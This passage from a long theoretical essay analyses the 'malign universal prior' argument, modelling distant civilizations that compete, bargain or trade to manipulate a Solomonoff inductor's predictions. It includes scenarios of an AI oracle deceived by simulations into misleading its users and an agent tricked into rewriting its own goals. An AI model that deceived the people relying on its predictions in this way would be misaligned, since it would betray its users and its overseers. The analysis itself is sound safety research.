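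### A contest for the prize

Economists have studied a similar rivalry since the 1960s. In a *contest*, people compete by spending resources that they don't get back if they lose, for example on lawyers, lobbying or armies. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón gives the example of two political parties that buy advertising, each with a chance of taking office equal to its share of the total. This is a *Tullock contest*, named after Gordon Tullock. The same formula can describe a prize that the contestants divide in those proportions. Economists didn't develop the theory with manipulators in mind, so applying it to them here is only an illustration.

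The formula suits an inductor better than it suits many human contests. It implies that if one contestant drops out, the relative chances of the others stay the same. Economists have to assume this about a contest, and Corchón considers it debatable, because in a sports league one team's matches can decide which of two other teams finishes first. For an inductor, it follows from the way the inductor updates its beliefs, since ruling out a program doesn't change the ratio between the weights of the remaining programs.

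The rivals may differ in how much they value the prize and how efficiently they can compete for it. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives a payoff formula that allows for both:

payoff of *i* = *v*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ / (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ) − *c*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ

Here *b* is a contestant's bid, *v* is the value it places on the whole prize, and *c* is the effort it spends per unit of bid. A civilization's bid is the weight it puts behind its preferred prediction. If its universe takes ten more bits to describe than a rival's, the same weight takes 1,024 times the effort, so *c* is 1,024 times as high. A civilization can make up for this by valuing the prize more, since the shares depend on the ratio of *v* to *c*.

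*Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) shows that when *n* equally strong rivals value a prize equally, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize's value in a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing only their own effort. Together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value, and each has a net gain of 1/*n*² of it.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each gains after costs |
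|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% |

The percentages are shares of the prize. The table assumes that the manipulators are already so far ahead of the intended model that it doesn't matter. Almost all of this spending is wasted, because equal rivals would get the same shares if they all spent a tenth as much. But each would then be tempted to spend a little more than the others.

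If the intended model does matter, rivalry makes the inductor's predictions worse. In the earlier model, a lone manipulator competed for a prize worth 1% of everything it had at home, and its best effort left the intended model with about 32% of the posterior. With the same figures, two equal rivals would leave it with about 17%, and ten would leave it with about 11%. Each manipulator would gain much less, but together they would put more weight on false predictions.

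### How many would stay in?

The waste is much smaller when one rival is clearly stronger. If two civilizations are ten bits apart and value the prize equally, each spends about 0.1% of that value and the stronger gets 99.9% of the prize. The weaker spends little because its effort brings poor returns, and the stronger needs little to stay ahead. The weaker spends nearly all of the 0.1% it wins, so it would give up if competing also took even a tiny fixed amount of resources. If the civilizations are only one bit apart, each spends about 22% of the prize's value and the stronger gets two thirds of the prize.

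Sheremeta says experiments have often confirmed this discouragement of weaker contestants. With many civilizations of unequal strength, it could drive nearly all of them out. If there is one willing civilization at each program length from 40 bits upwards, only the two simplest compete in equilibrium. The third would get back only about 75% of its initial spending, and even less of any further spending. Even if the number of civilizations doubles with each extra bit, only the three simplest take part. The 40-bit civilization gets 60% of the prize, the two 41-bit civilizations get 20% each, and the four 42-bit civilizations stay out.

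Cornes and Hartley (2001) found that total spending in large contests generally approaches the value of the prize, even when the contestants differ. The contests in the examples above stay small because each extra bit halves the return on effort. A contest with a hundred active rivals would require about a hundred civilizations of almost equal strength, because a newcomer facing 100 equals would join only if its weight per unit of effort were more than 99% of theirs.

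Xu's point about exponential weights is therefore stronger than it first appears. Having many complicated civilizations around doesn't dilute a simple one's influence, because they have no reason to compete with it. Dilution is a serious problem only for civilizations with many near equals trying to influence the same decision.

For those civilizations, the fixed amount each must spend on research determines how many can profit. If each rival must spend 1% of the prize on research before it can write anything, ten equal rivals break even, and an eleventh would make them all lose. If research requires 30% of the prize, there is room for only one. Dilution can remove the motive for latecomers, but research would deter everyone only if it required more than a civilization could gain with no rivals. This agrees with Christiano's reply that falling returns limit the number of manipulators without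 reducing it to zero.

People in laboratory experiments don't reduce their efforts as much as the theory predicts. Across 30 experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, they typically spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. In one of them, more than 40% of participants spent money to win a contest with no prize, apparently because they enjoyed winning. Experiments with students playing for a few dollars are weak evidence about civilizations with billions of years to plan. But if some manipulators also enjoyed winning, rivalry would increase the amount of manipulation.

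Because only a limited number of civilizations can gain by joining, equal civilizations also have to coordinate. If 100 of them would each need to use resources worth 1% of the prize on research, and all reason alike, they might all join and end up worse off, or all stay out and leave the intended model unchallenged. They can't see which of the others have joined, so they need some other way to decide who acts.

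### Taking turns by lottery

Xu considers an especially crowded case, in which 100 universes with equal influence and different preferences compete for every decision. He suggests that each civilization could act with 1% probability. Each would then get a hundredth of the resources on average, which might be worthwhile if the resources were vast enough.

Even if each civilization made only one draw, this wouldn't work very well as a raffle in which one civilization wins everything. The draws would be independent, so there would be a 37% chance that no civilization acted and a 26% chance that two or more did.

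But the lottery doesn't pick a single winner across the universal prior, which includes programs in which the chance events turn out differently. Each civilization acts in about 1% of its programs by weight, so the inductor gives all 100 messages equal weight, just as it would if every civilization always acted.

If each of the 100 civilizations acts with a probability of 1%, its expected effort falls by 99%, and the group together has as much weight as one civilization that always acts. If that one civilization would outweigh the intended model by 1,000 to 1, the group still has 99.9% of the posterior, and each civilization's text has about 1%.

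Whether this is enough depends on how the inductor's owners use its probabilities. If they sample a text from them, each civilization has about a 1% chance of getting the whole prize, just as it would in a raffle. But if they act only on a text to which the inductor assigns at least 99% probability, none of the 100 texts qualifies, and the civilizations gain nothing.

To pick a single winner, the civilizations would have to base the draw on something they all know about each decision. They have to work out the inductor's data anyway, so they could treat those data as one number, divide it by 100, and use the remainder to pick the winner. Every version of every civilization would get the same result. The chosen civilization would write its own text, and the other 99 would not try to influence that decision. Over many decisions, each civilization would win about one in a hundred, and the winner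 of each decision could get 99.9% of the posterior.

This version requires much more knowledge than tossing a coin. The civilizations need the same list of participants in the same order, and they must pick the same rule from the many that would work. If half used the last digits of the data and half used the first, they would often choose different winners. An inductor that only reasons about them would have to work out the rule too. If it knew only that each of the 100 acts equally often, it would divide its belief among their texts as before.

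A losing civilization would also be tempted to write anyway, because matching the winner's effort would get it half of the posterior. Xu thinks the participants wouldn't cheat, for the same reasons that motivate functional decision theory. If they all use the same decision procedure and it cheats when it loses, every loser cheats, and they are back in the contest, where each gains 0.01% of the prize instead of about 1%. But civilizations from 100 different universes may not use the same procedure, and each has to judge how similar the others are to itself.

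A lottery with equal tickets would also be unfair when some civilizations are stronger than others. A civilization ten bits ahead of its only rival can expect to gain 99.8% of the prize by competing, so it has no reason to accept an even chance. A lottery that everyone would accept has to give stronger civilizations more tickets, which means the participants have to negotiate.

### Bargains among manipulators

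Christiano expected manipulators to compete mainly with each other if they had a large lead over the intended model. He thought it reasonably likely that they would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources. They would then use only enough resources for manipulators as a group to dominate the posterior.

In an ordinary contest between equals, the best bargain is for everyone to make no effort and accept equal chances. Manipulators can't do this, because the intended model would win if none of them wrote, but they can still save most of their effort. With the earlier figures, ten rivals would each gain about 0.8% of the prize. If they acted as one and divided the proceeds, each would gain about 4.7%, nearly six times as much.

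The simplest agreement is to write the same text. The text could be a program that builds monuments on dead planets and supports happy lives on the others, which might give each side more than half of what it wants. The participants would no longer split the posterior, so they could also persuade owners who demand 99% confidence. Christiano expected such civilizations to use their influence to promote compromise values, but recognized that few people shared his confidence in such cooperation.

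Corchón describes a result, obtained with Dahm, in which a generalized version of the contest formula gives the same shares as a standard solution to bargaining problems where each party's effort determines its bargaining power. Manipulators could therefore divide the benefits by agreeing to the shares that a contest would have given them, without holding the contest. But if the shares depended on actual effort, each manipulator would have a reason to put in more, and the waste would return. They would need to base the shares on something that nobody can inflate, such as the simplicity of each universe in the inductor's language.

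The civilization in the simplest universe should then write for the whole group. If another member's universe takes ten more bits to specify, that member would need 1,024 times as many resources to add the same weight. But the other members would depend on the writer, which could leave their values out of the text without their ever finding out.

The timing of a bargain matters because a civilization's bargaining position changes when it discovers how simple its physics is. Once it knows it has a ten-bit lead, it would give up at most about 0.2% of the prize to avoid a contest. Before then, it doesn't know whether it will be the stronger or the weaker party. If its values are easily satisfied, it may much prefer a guaranteed half of a galaxy to an even chance of all or nothing. A civilization whose values have no diminishing returns gains very little from such a bargain, because the contest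 already gives it an average of 49.9% of the prize. For civilizations like that, bargains are mainly valuable between near equals, who would otherwise waste half of the prize or more.

The civilizations would have to agree without exchanging messages. Xu suggests that civilizations in different universes could form collectives through *acausal trade*, in which each party does its share because it predicts that the others will do theirs, and he warns that this "leads to much weirdness". The participants have to predict each other quite accurately, so *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists coordination as a possible obstacle. Civilizations in computable universes have no oracle for the universal prior, and they may find it difficult to reason about one another.

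Civilizations that try to influence an inductor may be unusually good at keeping bargains with each other. When the inductor only reasons about them, causal reasoners have no motive to try to influence it. The civilizations that do try are evidential or functional reasoners, who can also see a reason to keep a bargain with someone they will never meet. But a civilization may be confident that an inductor has predicted its choice correctly and still doubt that a rival with different physics and values reasons as it does.

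A bargain could also restore the conclusion of the cancelling argument. Suppose each of two civilizations values its best outcome at 1, its worst, which is the other's best, at −1, and the true prediction at 0. The difference between winning and losing is 2, so in a contest each spends 0.5 and on average ends up 0.5 worse off than if both had left the inductor alone. If they can trust each other, they should agree to write nothing. But this works only if nobody else is interested, because a third civilization would face no competition, and the first two would then have a reason to start writing again.

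### When captured universes add weight

So far we have assumed that each civilization has a fixed amount of strength, but a civilization could gain more by using the channels of universes it captures. Xu was unsure whether this effect would be strong or nonexistent, but suggested that in the limit, the simplest civilizations according to a given prior might have most of the influence over that prior.

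The invented figures from earlier show how both could be true. The manipulators' home universe and channel took 40 bits to specify, and each target universe took 110. If a captured universe has a channel that takes another ten bits, that channel has a weight of 2^(−120), which is negligible next to the 2^(−40) of the manipulators' own channel. But if the manipulators captured all 2^100 target universes in the example, the channels in those universes would have a combined weight of 2^(−20), about a million times the weight of the manipulators' original channel.

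Manipulators can gain weight as a group without changing the balance between rivals. Suppose A's own channels have a weight of 3, B's have a weight of 1, and the universes they can capture have channels with a combined weight of 96. If each captures universes in proportion to its share of the posterior, A ends up with 75 and B with 25. Both have much more weight relative to the intended model, but the ratio between them is still three to one.

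The balance can change completely if the owners of inductors always follow the more likely prediction. A could then capture everything and hold 99 against B's 1, but it would be equally consistent for B to capture everything and hold 97 against A's 3. The universes share no timeline, so A can't rely on having started first. The simplest civilization therefore need not have the most influence in this case, contrary to Xu's suggestion.

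Captured universes could also help a civilization influence inductors whose language gives its own universe a long description. If A's home universe takes 60 bits to specify in some language and A captures a universe that takes only 45, A gains 15 bits with inductors that use that language. Civilizations that had avoided competing because their home universes had short descriptions in different languages might then compete.

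All of this requires the captured universes to be computable. A universe that contains an exact Solomonoff inductor is uncomputable, at least once events there depend on the inductor's answers. Manipulators who captured such a universe could use its resources, but nothing they wrote there would add to their weight in the universal prior. They could add to that weight only by capturing universes whose owners rely on an approximation or on abstract reasoning about the prior.

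## Would trade, cooperation or simulation serve such a civilization better?

Manipulators who bargain with each other only decide how to divide what they take from the inductor's owners. A civilization could instead offer the owners something in return for their resources. It could also help distant strangers, on the grounds that others who reason as it does will then probably help it. Or it could ignore the universal prior and run huge numbers of simulations of whoever makes the decision it wants to change. Like manipulation, these plans are meant to affect universes the civilization can never reach, so they compete with manipulation for the civilization's resources.

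### An exchange and a capture

Two civilizations in separate universes, A and B, could both gain from trade if each valued 1 unit of resources spent on its goals in the other's universe as much as 3 units spent at home. For example, A might care about art everywhere and have already filled its own universe with it, while B might care about relieving suffering everywhere and have already relieved most of it at home. If each spends 10 units on the other's goals, each gives up 10 units and gains the equivalent of 30, so both end up 20 ahead.

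Now suppose A manipulates an inductor in B's universe and captures 10 of B's units. The research and writing use 4 of A's own units. A also loses the benefit of 3 captured units because B's people discover part of the deception and resist it. A gains 3 × 7 − 4 = 17, and B loses 10. A would have done slightly better by exchange, and B much better. If B does the same to A, each gains 17 and loses 10, for a net gain of only 7. Mutual manipulation redirects the same resources as the exchange, but each side wastes 13 units' worth of value.

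With other figures, A would prefer to manipulate. A gives up 10 for B's help in the exchange, while in the capture it loses 13, made up of 4 in effort and 9 in wasted benefits. If nothing went to waste and the effort were tiny, as it might be with the 400-bit lead in Christiano's example, A would gain almost 30 from manipulation. A civilization that cares only about its own goals will therefore manipulate if it would lose less by deceiving the other side than by trading with it. But exchange has an advantage not counted in these figures, because it could work with any civilization that thinks about distant partners, while manipulation can affect only decisions that somebody bases on an inductor.

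### Trade between civilizations that model each other

Manipulators might use acausal trade to bargain with each other, but A could also offer such a trade to B. A can't observe what B does or punish it for cheating. It can only predict B, perhaps by studying a program that makes B's decisions, and B can predict A in the same way. The basic policy, which Caspar Oesterheld describes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, is to cooperate if and only if the other side does. If A plans to take B's help and give nothing, B predicts this and gives nothing either.

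A's choice depends on B's, which depends on A's. If each simulates the other to decide, A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the mathematician Andrew Critch argues that the two sides should write proofs about each other instead, because a proof can refer to itself without an infinite regress.

He points to a short result called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that both civilizations keep the bargain, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose both keep the bargain if they can prove □x → x, which means that a proof of their cooperation would guarantee it. Their policies together give

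□(□x → x) → x

If x is true, then □x → x is also true, because anything implies a true statement. So anyone who had a proof of x could turn it into a proof of □x → x, and by their policies both sides would then keep the bargain. This reasoning is itself a proof of □x → x, so the condition in their policies holds, and both keep the bargain without simulating anything.

The lemma shows that mutual prediction need not be circular, but it applies to policies that each side can state exactly. A civilization's way of deciding is too complex to state in one line, and B may have no exact description of how A decides. One reviewer of Critch's post agreed that acausal trade would normally rely on abstract reasoning, but doubted that proofs are the right model for it. Searching for proofs is intractable, and nobody knows how to extend these results far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma.

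Trade may be no harder for A than manipulation, which also requires A to predict people it will never meet. But trade also requires B to find A among all possible civilizations, work out what A wants, and judge whether A would give anything in return.

### Cooperation without a particular partner

Oesterheld proposes a form of cooperation that doesn't require this mutual modelling. He begins with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and answer it without talking to each other. Each reply of C earns every other participant $2, and each reply of D earns the person who sent it $5. Everyone gets $38 if they all reply C, but only $5 if they all reply D. Yet each participant gets $5 more by replying D, whatever the others do.

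If the participants know that they think about such problems in similar ways, a participant who decides on C has evidence that others will too. The 19 others can give a participant up to $38, so choosing C is better if it raises each one's probability of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*. When he tried a version of the game on friends and colleagues, 14 of the 20 defected.

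Oesterheld thinks civilizations in a large universe have different goals and sometimes get a chance to advance a stranger's goals with little harm to their own. If a civilization takes such chances, it has evidence that others who reason like it do the same, including some who can help it. The argument is evidential, but he thinks it works under most alternatives to causal decision theory.

A civilization can help one group and be helped by another. In one game, the participants form a long line without knowing their positions. Each can give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, but a participant who gives has evidence that the person before them did too. If participants know their positions, the first knows that nobody comes before them and keeps the $2. The second can work this out and does the same, and the same reasoning may stop everyone else in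 the line from giving.

One of Oesterheld's examples closely resembles the situation of a Solomonoff inductor's owner. Luca believes that ordinary computation can't produce consciousness, so he doesn't care what happens in computable universes. He has used a supercomputer to work out what beings in those universes want, and he could satisfy some of their wishes with little effort, though they can do nothing for him. Oesterheld concludes that Luca should still help them, because this makes it more likely that people Luca can't help will promote his goals elsewhere. If the owners of exact inductors reasoned like this, beings in computable universes could get some of what they want without deceiving anyone.

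But Oesterheld limits this help to others who cooperate for the same reason. Excluding everyone else does not affect the cooperators, so they have no reason to object. Beings who would rather deceive Luca than help strangers might therefore lose their claim to his help.

### Would the decisions be similar enough?

Oesterheld argues that civilizations with different values can make correlated decisions, because a method of making decisions can serve almost any goal. Two civilizations could follow the same decision theory while one promotes art and the other tries to prevent suffering. This is a reply to the objection that a civilization's decisions may be correlated only with those of near-copies, which would mostly share its values and have nothing to trade.

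Even so, the correlation may be weak. For two parties who can each help the other, Oesterheld derives the condition

benefit to the other > own sacrifice / (P(C | C) − P(C | D))

P(C | C) is the probability that the other side cooperates if you do, and P(C | D) is the probability that it cooperates if you don't. In the exchange between A and B, the benefit is three times the sacrifice, so cooperating is worthwhile only if P(C | C) exceeds P(C | D) by more than 1/3. With many parties, the correlation with each can be far weaker. If your cooperating makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10 million. Oesterheld argues that this differs from Pascal's mugging, where the reward almost certainly never arrives, because some of the many largely independent decisions will almost certainly be to cooperate.

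Some civilizations might instead tend to do the opposite of what a given civilization does. Oesterheld considers this unlikely to matter much, partly because negative correlation can't be widespread. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

A harder problem is that learning what others will do can remove the correlation between their choices and one's own. In one version of the letter game, a postal worker who predicts people almost perfectly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect, so the participant's own choice is no longer evidence about theirs. The inhabitants of Christiano's story are in a similar position, because they have already simulated astronomical numbers of civilizations. If they know how often others cooperate, their own decision adds little evidence. An updateless civilization avoids this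 problem, but for others, the research they needed for manipulation might remove their reason to cooperate.

Many of the best-placed manipulators may also not believe that there are other universes to cooperate with. Oesterheld notes that people in a complicated universe may find it simpler to suppose that many universes exist than that only theirs does. In a universe with very simple laws, like the Game of Life, it may be simpler to suppose that there is only one. Its inhabitants would then cooperate only with others in their own universe, and they would also have no motive to manipulate inductors in other universes.

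Finally, helping others requires some idea of what they want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If someone reproduced nearly all of them but left out boredom, for example, the result might be one excellent experience repeated forever. A well-meaning stranger could easily spend resources on something nobody wants. Oesterheld answers that cooperators don't need to aim at one species. A slightly wrong guess still benefits someone if the values of evolved beings fill a continuous region, though it may benefit no one if those values form small, separate clusters. Manipulators avoid this problem because they know their own values, but they must match an inductor's data exactly.

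### How much would each side give?

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns the proposal into a bargaining model. He assumes very many civilizations, each of which cares about what happens in all their universes, so what one does in its own universe is a negligible part of what it cares about. Its choice matters mainly because others decide in the same way. Civilizations with the same goals lose something when they compromise but gain when civilizations with other goals also compromise.

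If there are only two kinds of civilization, A's kind benefits when

P(another civilization is like B) × gain from its help > P(it is like A) × loss from compromising

In the example, the gain is 30 and the loss is 10, so A should cooperate if it thinks more than a quarter of other civilizations are like B. If it thinks they all share its goals, it has no one to trade with.

Uncertainty can quickly reduce the gains from trade. Suppose each civilization divides its resources between the two goals, and spending four times as much on a goal achieves twice as much. If each kind expects half of the others to be of the opposite kind, the best symmetric deal is to give away half of their resources, and each gains 41%. If each expects only a quarter to be of the opposite kind, they should give away 10%, and the gain falls to about 5%. If each expects a tenth, they should give away about 1%, for a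 gain of 0.6%. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease", which occurs because there are fewer partners and each gives less. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value.

The civilizations must also settle on a deal without talking. Treutlein uses *dependency equilibria*, in which each party makes the best choice available given what it can infer from that choice about the others. He proves that an outcome can be such an equilibrium if it is better for everyone than the result of their ordinary, uncoordinated choices. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but on many different terms of trade. He suggests that civilizations might converge on the *Nash bargaining solution*, the deal that maximizes the product of both sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

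What happens without an agreement can depend on who can manipulate whom. Suppose A and B can each give at most 10 units. If neither can manipulate the other, the Nash solution is the equal exchange, which leaves both 20 ahead. But if A can manipulate B and not vice versa, then without a deal A gains 17 and B loses 10. The Nash solution is now for A to give 6.5 units and receive 10, leaving A 23.5 ahead and B 9.5 ahead. A gets better terms because it could manipulate B, even though it never does. Treutlein thinks coercion should play no part in this kind of cooperation, because nobody makes explicit threats, but he leaves open what each side should assume will happen without a deal.

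When more than two civilizations cooperate, some of them might do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only with each other. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always prevent this. Two civilizations can also help each other in a way that harms a third, which would then prefer that nobody had cooperated. Even civilizations that all want to cooperate may therefore disagree about whom to cooperate with.

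### Many cheap simulations

A civilization could also try to influence a distant decision-maker by simulating it many times. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, argues that this is the general form of Christiano's argument and is easier to understand without the universal prior. His example is the oracle mentioned earlier, which advises humanity to accept an unfair treaty with aliens. People ask it whether their president will approve of their choice ten years later, for both war and the treaty.

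The simulators run many short simulations that contain only the oracle and its observations. They show the oracle an approving president if it recommends the treaty and a disapproving one if it recommends war. Suppose there are a million such simulations for every real oracle in the same position. An oracle that can't tell whether it is simulated gives itself about a one-in-a-million chance of being real. It predicts that the treaty will lead to approval, which is true in the simulations. The real oracle reasons the same way and misleads the people who consult it.

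In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many simulated oracles and infinitely many real ones, so the oracle needs a way to weight the places where it might be. Christiano's argument is the special case in which the oracle uses the universal prior. Simulators in a simple universe might then need only one simulation, in a place that is very easy to describe. With other weightings, simulators can make up for an ordinary location by running more copies.

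Matolcsi therefore considers several disputes about Christiano's argument irrelevant. It wouldn't matter whether life can arise in very simple programs or control their output, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. The oracle also wouldn't have to compute the universal prior, since a reasonable guess about who is likely to simulate it would be enough. But the simulators would still have to reproduce the oracle's observations and outnumber its real instances, and each extra bit doubles the number of simulations they need. Manipulators who write to a simple channel can get the same weight from a single copy of the data.

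The simpler version also doesn't explain the motive. The real oracle changes its advice only because it expects simulations to exist, so the simulators usually face Newcomb's problem again, and causal reasoners among them would not bother to run the simulations.

Matolcsi argues that people asked the oracle the wrong question. They wanted to know which decision would be best, and that depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. A real decision about the treaty might affect a large part of a universe, while a decision in a short simulation affects almost nothing. If a real decision matters a trillion times as much and there are a million simulations for each real case, the real case should still count a million times as much as all the simulations together. People who weight predictions by their stakes would therefore largely ignore short simulations. The simulators would have to make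 the simulated decisions matter too, perhaps by giving the simulated people real resources, and that would take much more than running a short simulation.

### Where manipulation still wins

| Plan | Who must reason about whom | Does the other side agree? | Is value created or moved? | What it uses up | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Manipulators predict the inductor's data and its owners' reactions; the inductor works out what they write | No | It moves resources and burns some | Research, simulation and channels | A shorter rival program, or owners who get timely feedback |
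| Acausal trade | Each side models the other's policy | Yes | It creates value for both | Modelling and payment | A partner who can't model the other side or wants nothing from it |
| Correlated cooperation | Each side estimates what others value and how many reason as it does | Yes, though nobody needs a particular partner | It creates value for cooperators as a group | Resources spent on others' goals | Weak correlation, or prior knowledge of others' choices |
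| Mass simulation | Simulators reproduce the decision-maker's observations; the decision-maker estimates who would simulate it | No | It moves resources and burns some | Computing power for each copy | Owners who weight predictions by what is at stake |

The cooperative plans fail when the other side has resources but doesn't think about distant partners. Suppose B's people use an inductor to choose their next program and have never considered what a civilization in another universe might offer them. If A spends 10 units on their goals, they do nothing differently, and A loses 10. A still gains 17 by manipulating the inductor, because that requires only the inductor, not its owners, to reason about A.

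Manipulation is also the better option when B wants nothing that A can provide. Oesterheld describes a species that cares only about its own members, whose bodies can't exist under our laws of physics. We couldn't help such a species, even if it understood Newcomb's problem better than we do. The owners of an exact Solomonoff inductor might be equally hard to help, because their universe permits more computation than any computable one and may already contain everything they want. If they also lack Luca's reasons for generosity, a civilization can get their resources only by deceiving them.

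In other cases, there is no deal to make. If A wants to fill a galaxy with something that B considers horrible, B might lose more from the exchange than A could make up for. And some civilizations that have something to offer reason causally, so they would take A's help and give nothing in return.

A civilization could combine the approaches by cooperating with those who reciprocate and manipulating the rest. Oesterheld's argument doesn't clearly forbid this, since it allows cooperators to exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate. But he warns against excluding anyone else. In one of his examples, a powerful civilization meets a primitive one and could easily take everything it has. He thinks it should refrain if their decisions are sufficiently correlated, even though the primitive civilization can't repay it. An inductor's owners who have never thought about other universes might be in the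 same position, if they would cooperate given time to consider it.

### An open request for influence

The owner of the resources could also invite outside influence instead of waiting for someone to take it. Nick Bostrom (2014) proposed this in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* as a last resort for people who build a powerful AI before they know how to give it good values. They would give it a goal that AIs elsewhere can satisfy with very few resources but that it can't satisfy by itself. His example is the goal of having a "cookie", perhaps a particular one-megabyte file, exist in every region of the universe. Other AIs could then make the file in return for some influence over what the first AI does.

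In Bostrom's simplest formula, the AI's utility is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₁ measures its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of other AIs that have made the cookie, and γ is the importance of cookies. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 100 billion galaxies. It would give up about 0.1% of them, or 100 million galaxies, for one more percentage point of cookie makers. Bostrom writes a billion, which is ten times what his formula gives. If the other AIs captured just 1% of that value, 1% of them cared about humans, and human-friendly goals had 1% of the say among those, about a hundred galaxies would still go to human benefit.

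For a civilization that wants influence, making a file (a "cookie") is far easier than deceiving an inductor. An advanced AI has to be able to guess the recipe, but a list of plausible recipes is enough. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could make a septillion different cookies if each took no more resources to make than a floppy disk. Like manipulators, the cookie makers would cover many possibilities at once and produce something for a reader they will never meet, but this reader has asked for what they make.

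Openness doesn't remove the competition for influence. If the AI counts cookie makers, others have a reason to copy themselves to get more votes, and Bostrom notes that they might waste as much on this as the influence is worth. To prevent this, he would count only AIs that arose independently. A very large number of cookie makers could also divide the influence so finely that each share is worth no more than the cookie, so he suggests counting only those within a limited area. And if many AIs want the same cookie, each can leave the others to give up influence in exchange for it. Bostrom would therefore count only cookies that wouldn't have existed if this AI had wanted a different kind.

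An open offer would attract civilizations with little ability to manipulate, but perhaps not the most capable ones, since a manipulator who could capture everything with little effort would have no reason to settle for a small share. With γ at 0.1, the AI would give up at most about 9% of its galaxies, even if every other AI made the cookie, and those AIs would have to split that 9% among themselves.

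### Norms that many civilizations might share

Critch thinks it would be inefficient for civilizations to make deals one at a time. If many of them value the same thing, a civilization that produces it can earn rewards from all of them at once. Civilizations could also agree on norms, which he says are as easy to write down as trades, and refuse to deal with anyone who breaks them. He suspects that many civilizations would converge on norms about respecting boundaries, because living things and societies depend on boundaries to exist.

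Some of the norms he proposes would forbid manipulation. One is that if people open their minds to your influence, you should give them beliefs that are true and helpful. Another is that you should get a civilization's consent before you fill its surroundings with copies of yourself. A treacherous turn would violate the first norm, and the program that Xu describes as breaking into our universe would violate the second. If A has exchanges worth 20 units each with 50 partners, a capture that ends those exchanges would gain it 17 units and lose it 1,000.

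Critch doesn't claim that everyone would follow such norms, and he notes that humans often treat each other badly despite having similar ones. The reviewer of his post doubted that boundaries would be as central as he claims, because Critch had offered little mathematics to support the claim. Other civilizations' norms might also depend on facts we don't know. For example, most of them might hate logarithmic spirals, and we would be breaking an important norm without realizing it.

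The reviewer also thought that some civilizations would have less reason to be considerate because they had less to fear from others. It was also unclear to the reviewer whom the norms would protect. They might not cover humans, either because we aren't advanced enough or because our treatment of animals already makes us defectors. An embargo wouldn't hurt a civilization that wants nothing from trade, so these norms would do least to restrain manipulators with little use for trading partners.

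## If every civilization can foresee manipulation, is anyone left to deceive?

In the comments on his 2024 post, nostalgebraist argued that manipulators may also be potential victims, which gives them a reason for restraint even if they have no use for trade. A civilization that writes on channels itself lives inside a program, and it may want to know which one. If it uses the universal prior to find out, others can deceive it in the same way it deceives them.

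He was answering a commenter who had restated Christiano's argument. The commenter pictured an agent with a crude built-in module that estimates where the agent is among all computable universes, and the agent acts on this estimate without examining it. Manipulators get the module to estimate that the agent is probably in one of their simulations. The module might then predict that empty space will collapse within five minutes unless the agent takes certain steps that would rewrite its goals. The real agent takes those steps too, even though it isn't in a simulation.

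nostalgebraist asked where such agents would come from. If everything that exists is computable, nobody stands outside the programs looking in. Deceivers and deceived are all inside, trying to work out where they are. The deceivers would prefer to do this without interference, yet they use up resources to make interference normal for beings like themselves. If they can see this, so can everyone who reasons as they do, and he expected that nobody would then go through with it. Manipulation pays only if something separates the people who deceive from the people they deceive.

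### Choosing a policy before knowing one's role

Suppose a civilization does not yet know whether it will be able to manipulate somebody or will rely on an inductor that others can manipulate. The two roles are equally likely. With invented figures, a manipulator spends 1 unit and gains 10, and its victim loses 10. If every civilization follows a policy of manipulating, each can expect

½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × (−10) = −0.5

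If no civilization manipulates, each expects zero. If all do, the gains and losses cancel, but each has half a chance of having to spend 1 unit, so each expects to lose 0.5. The loss is larger if victims value what they lose more than the manipulators do. If a captured galaxy is worth 30 to its owners and 10 to its captors, each civilization expects to lose 10.5.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a civilization that knows it will never rely on an inductor. It can manipulate for a net gain of 9 and loses nothing when others do the same. More generally, if *q* is the chance of ending up as the victim, the shared policy is worth 9(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is positive whenever *q* is below about 47%. At 25%, it is worth 4.25 units. A civilization can also reduce its own *q* to zero by refusing to consult the universal prior about anything important.

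The argument for restraint also assumes, as correlated cooperation does, that a civilization's choice is correlated with the choices of others. Suppose the inductor actually runs its programs, so that a manipulator gets its 10 units whatever anyone else does. A civilization that decides to manipulate before it knows its role gains 4.5 units on average. If its decision makes the probability that others manipulate it higher by *r*, it also loses an average of 5*r* units. Restraint is better only if *r* is above 0.9, which requires civilizations to reason almost identically. If victims lose 30 units, the threshold falls to 0.3.

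Restraint is much easier to justify when the inductor only reasons about manipulators. nostalgebraist pointed out that someone who asks whether beings in general will manipulate the prior won't notice one civilization that decides to do it, so manipulating alone achieves nothing. Deciding to manipulate helps a civilization only to the extent that it raises the general expectation of manipulation. The civilization then gains 10*r* − 1 as a manipulator and loses 10*r* as a victim, which averages to −0.5 for any value of *r*. Causal, evidential and functional reasoners would all refrain, because any correlation strong enough to make manipulation work also makes the civilization more likely to be a victim.

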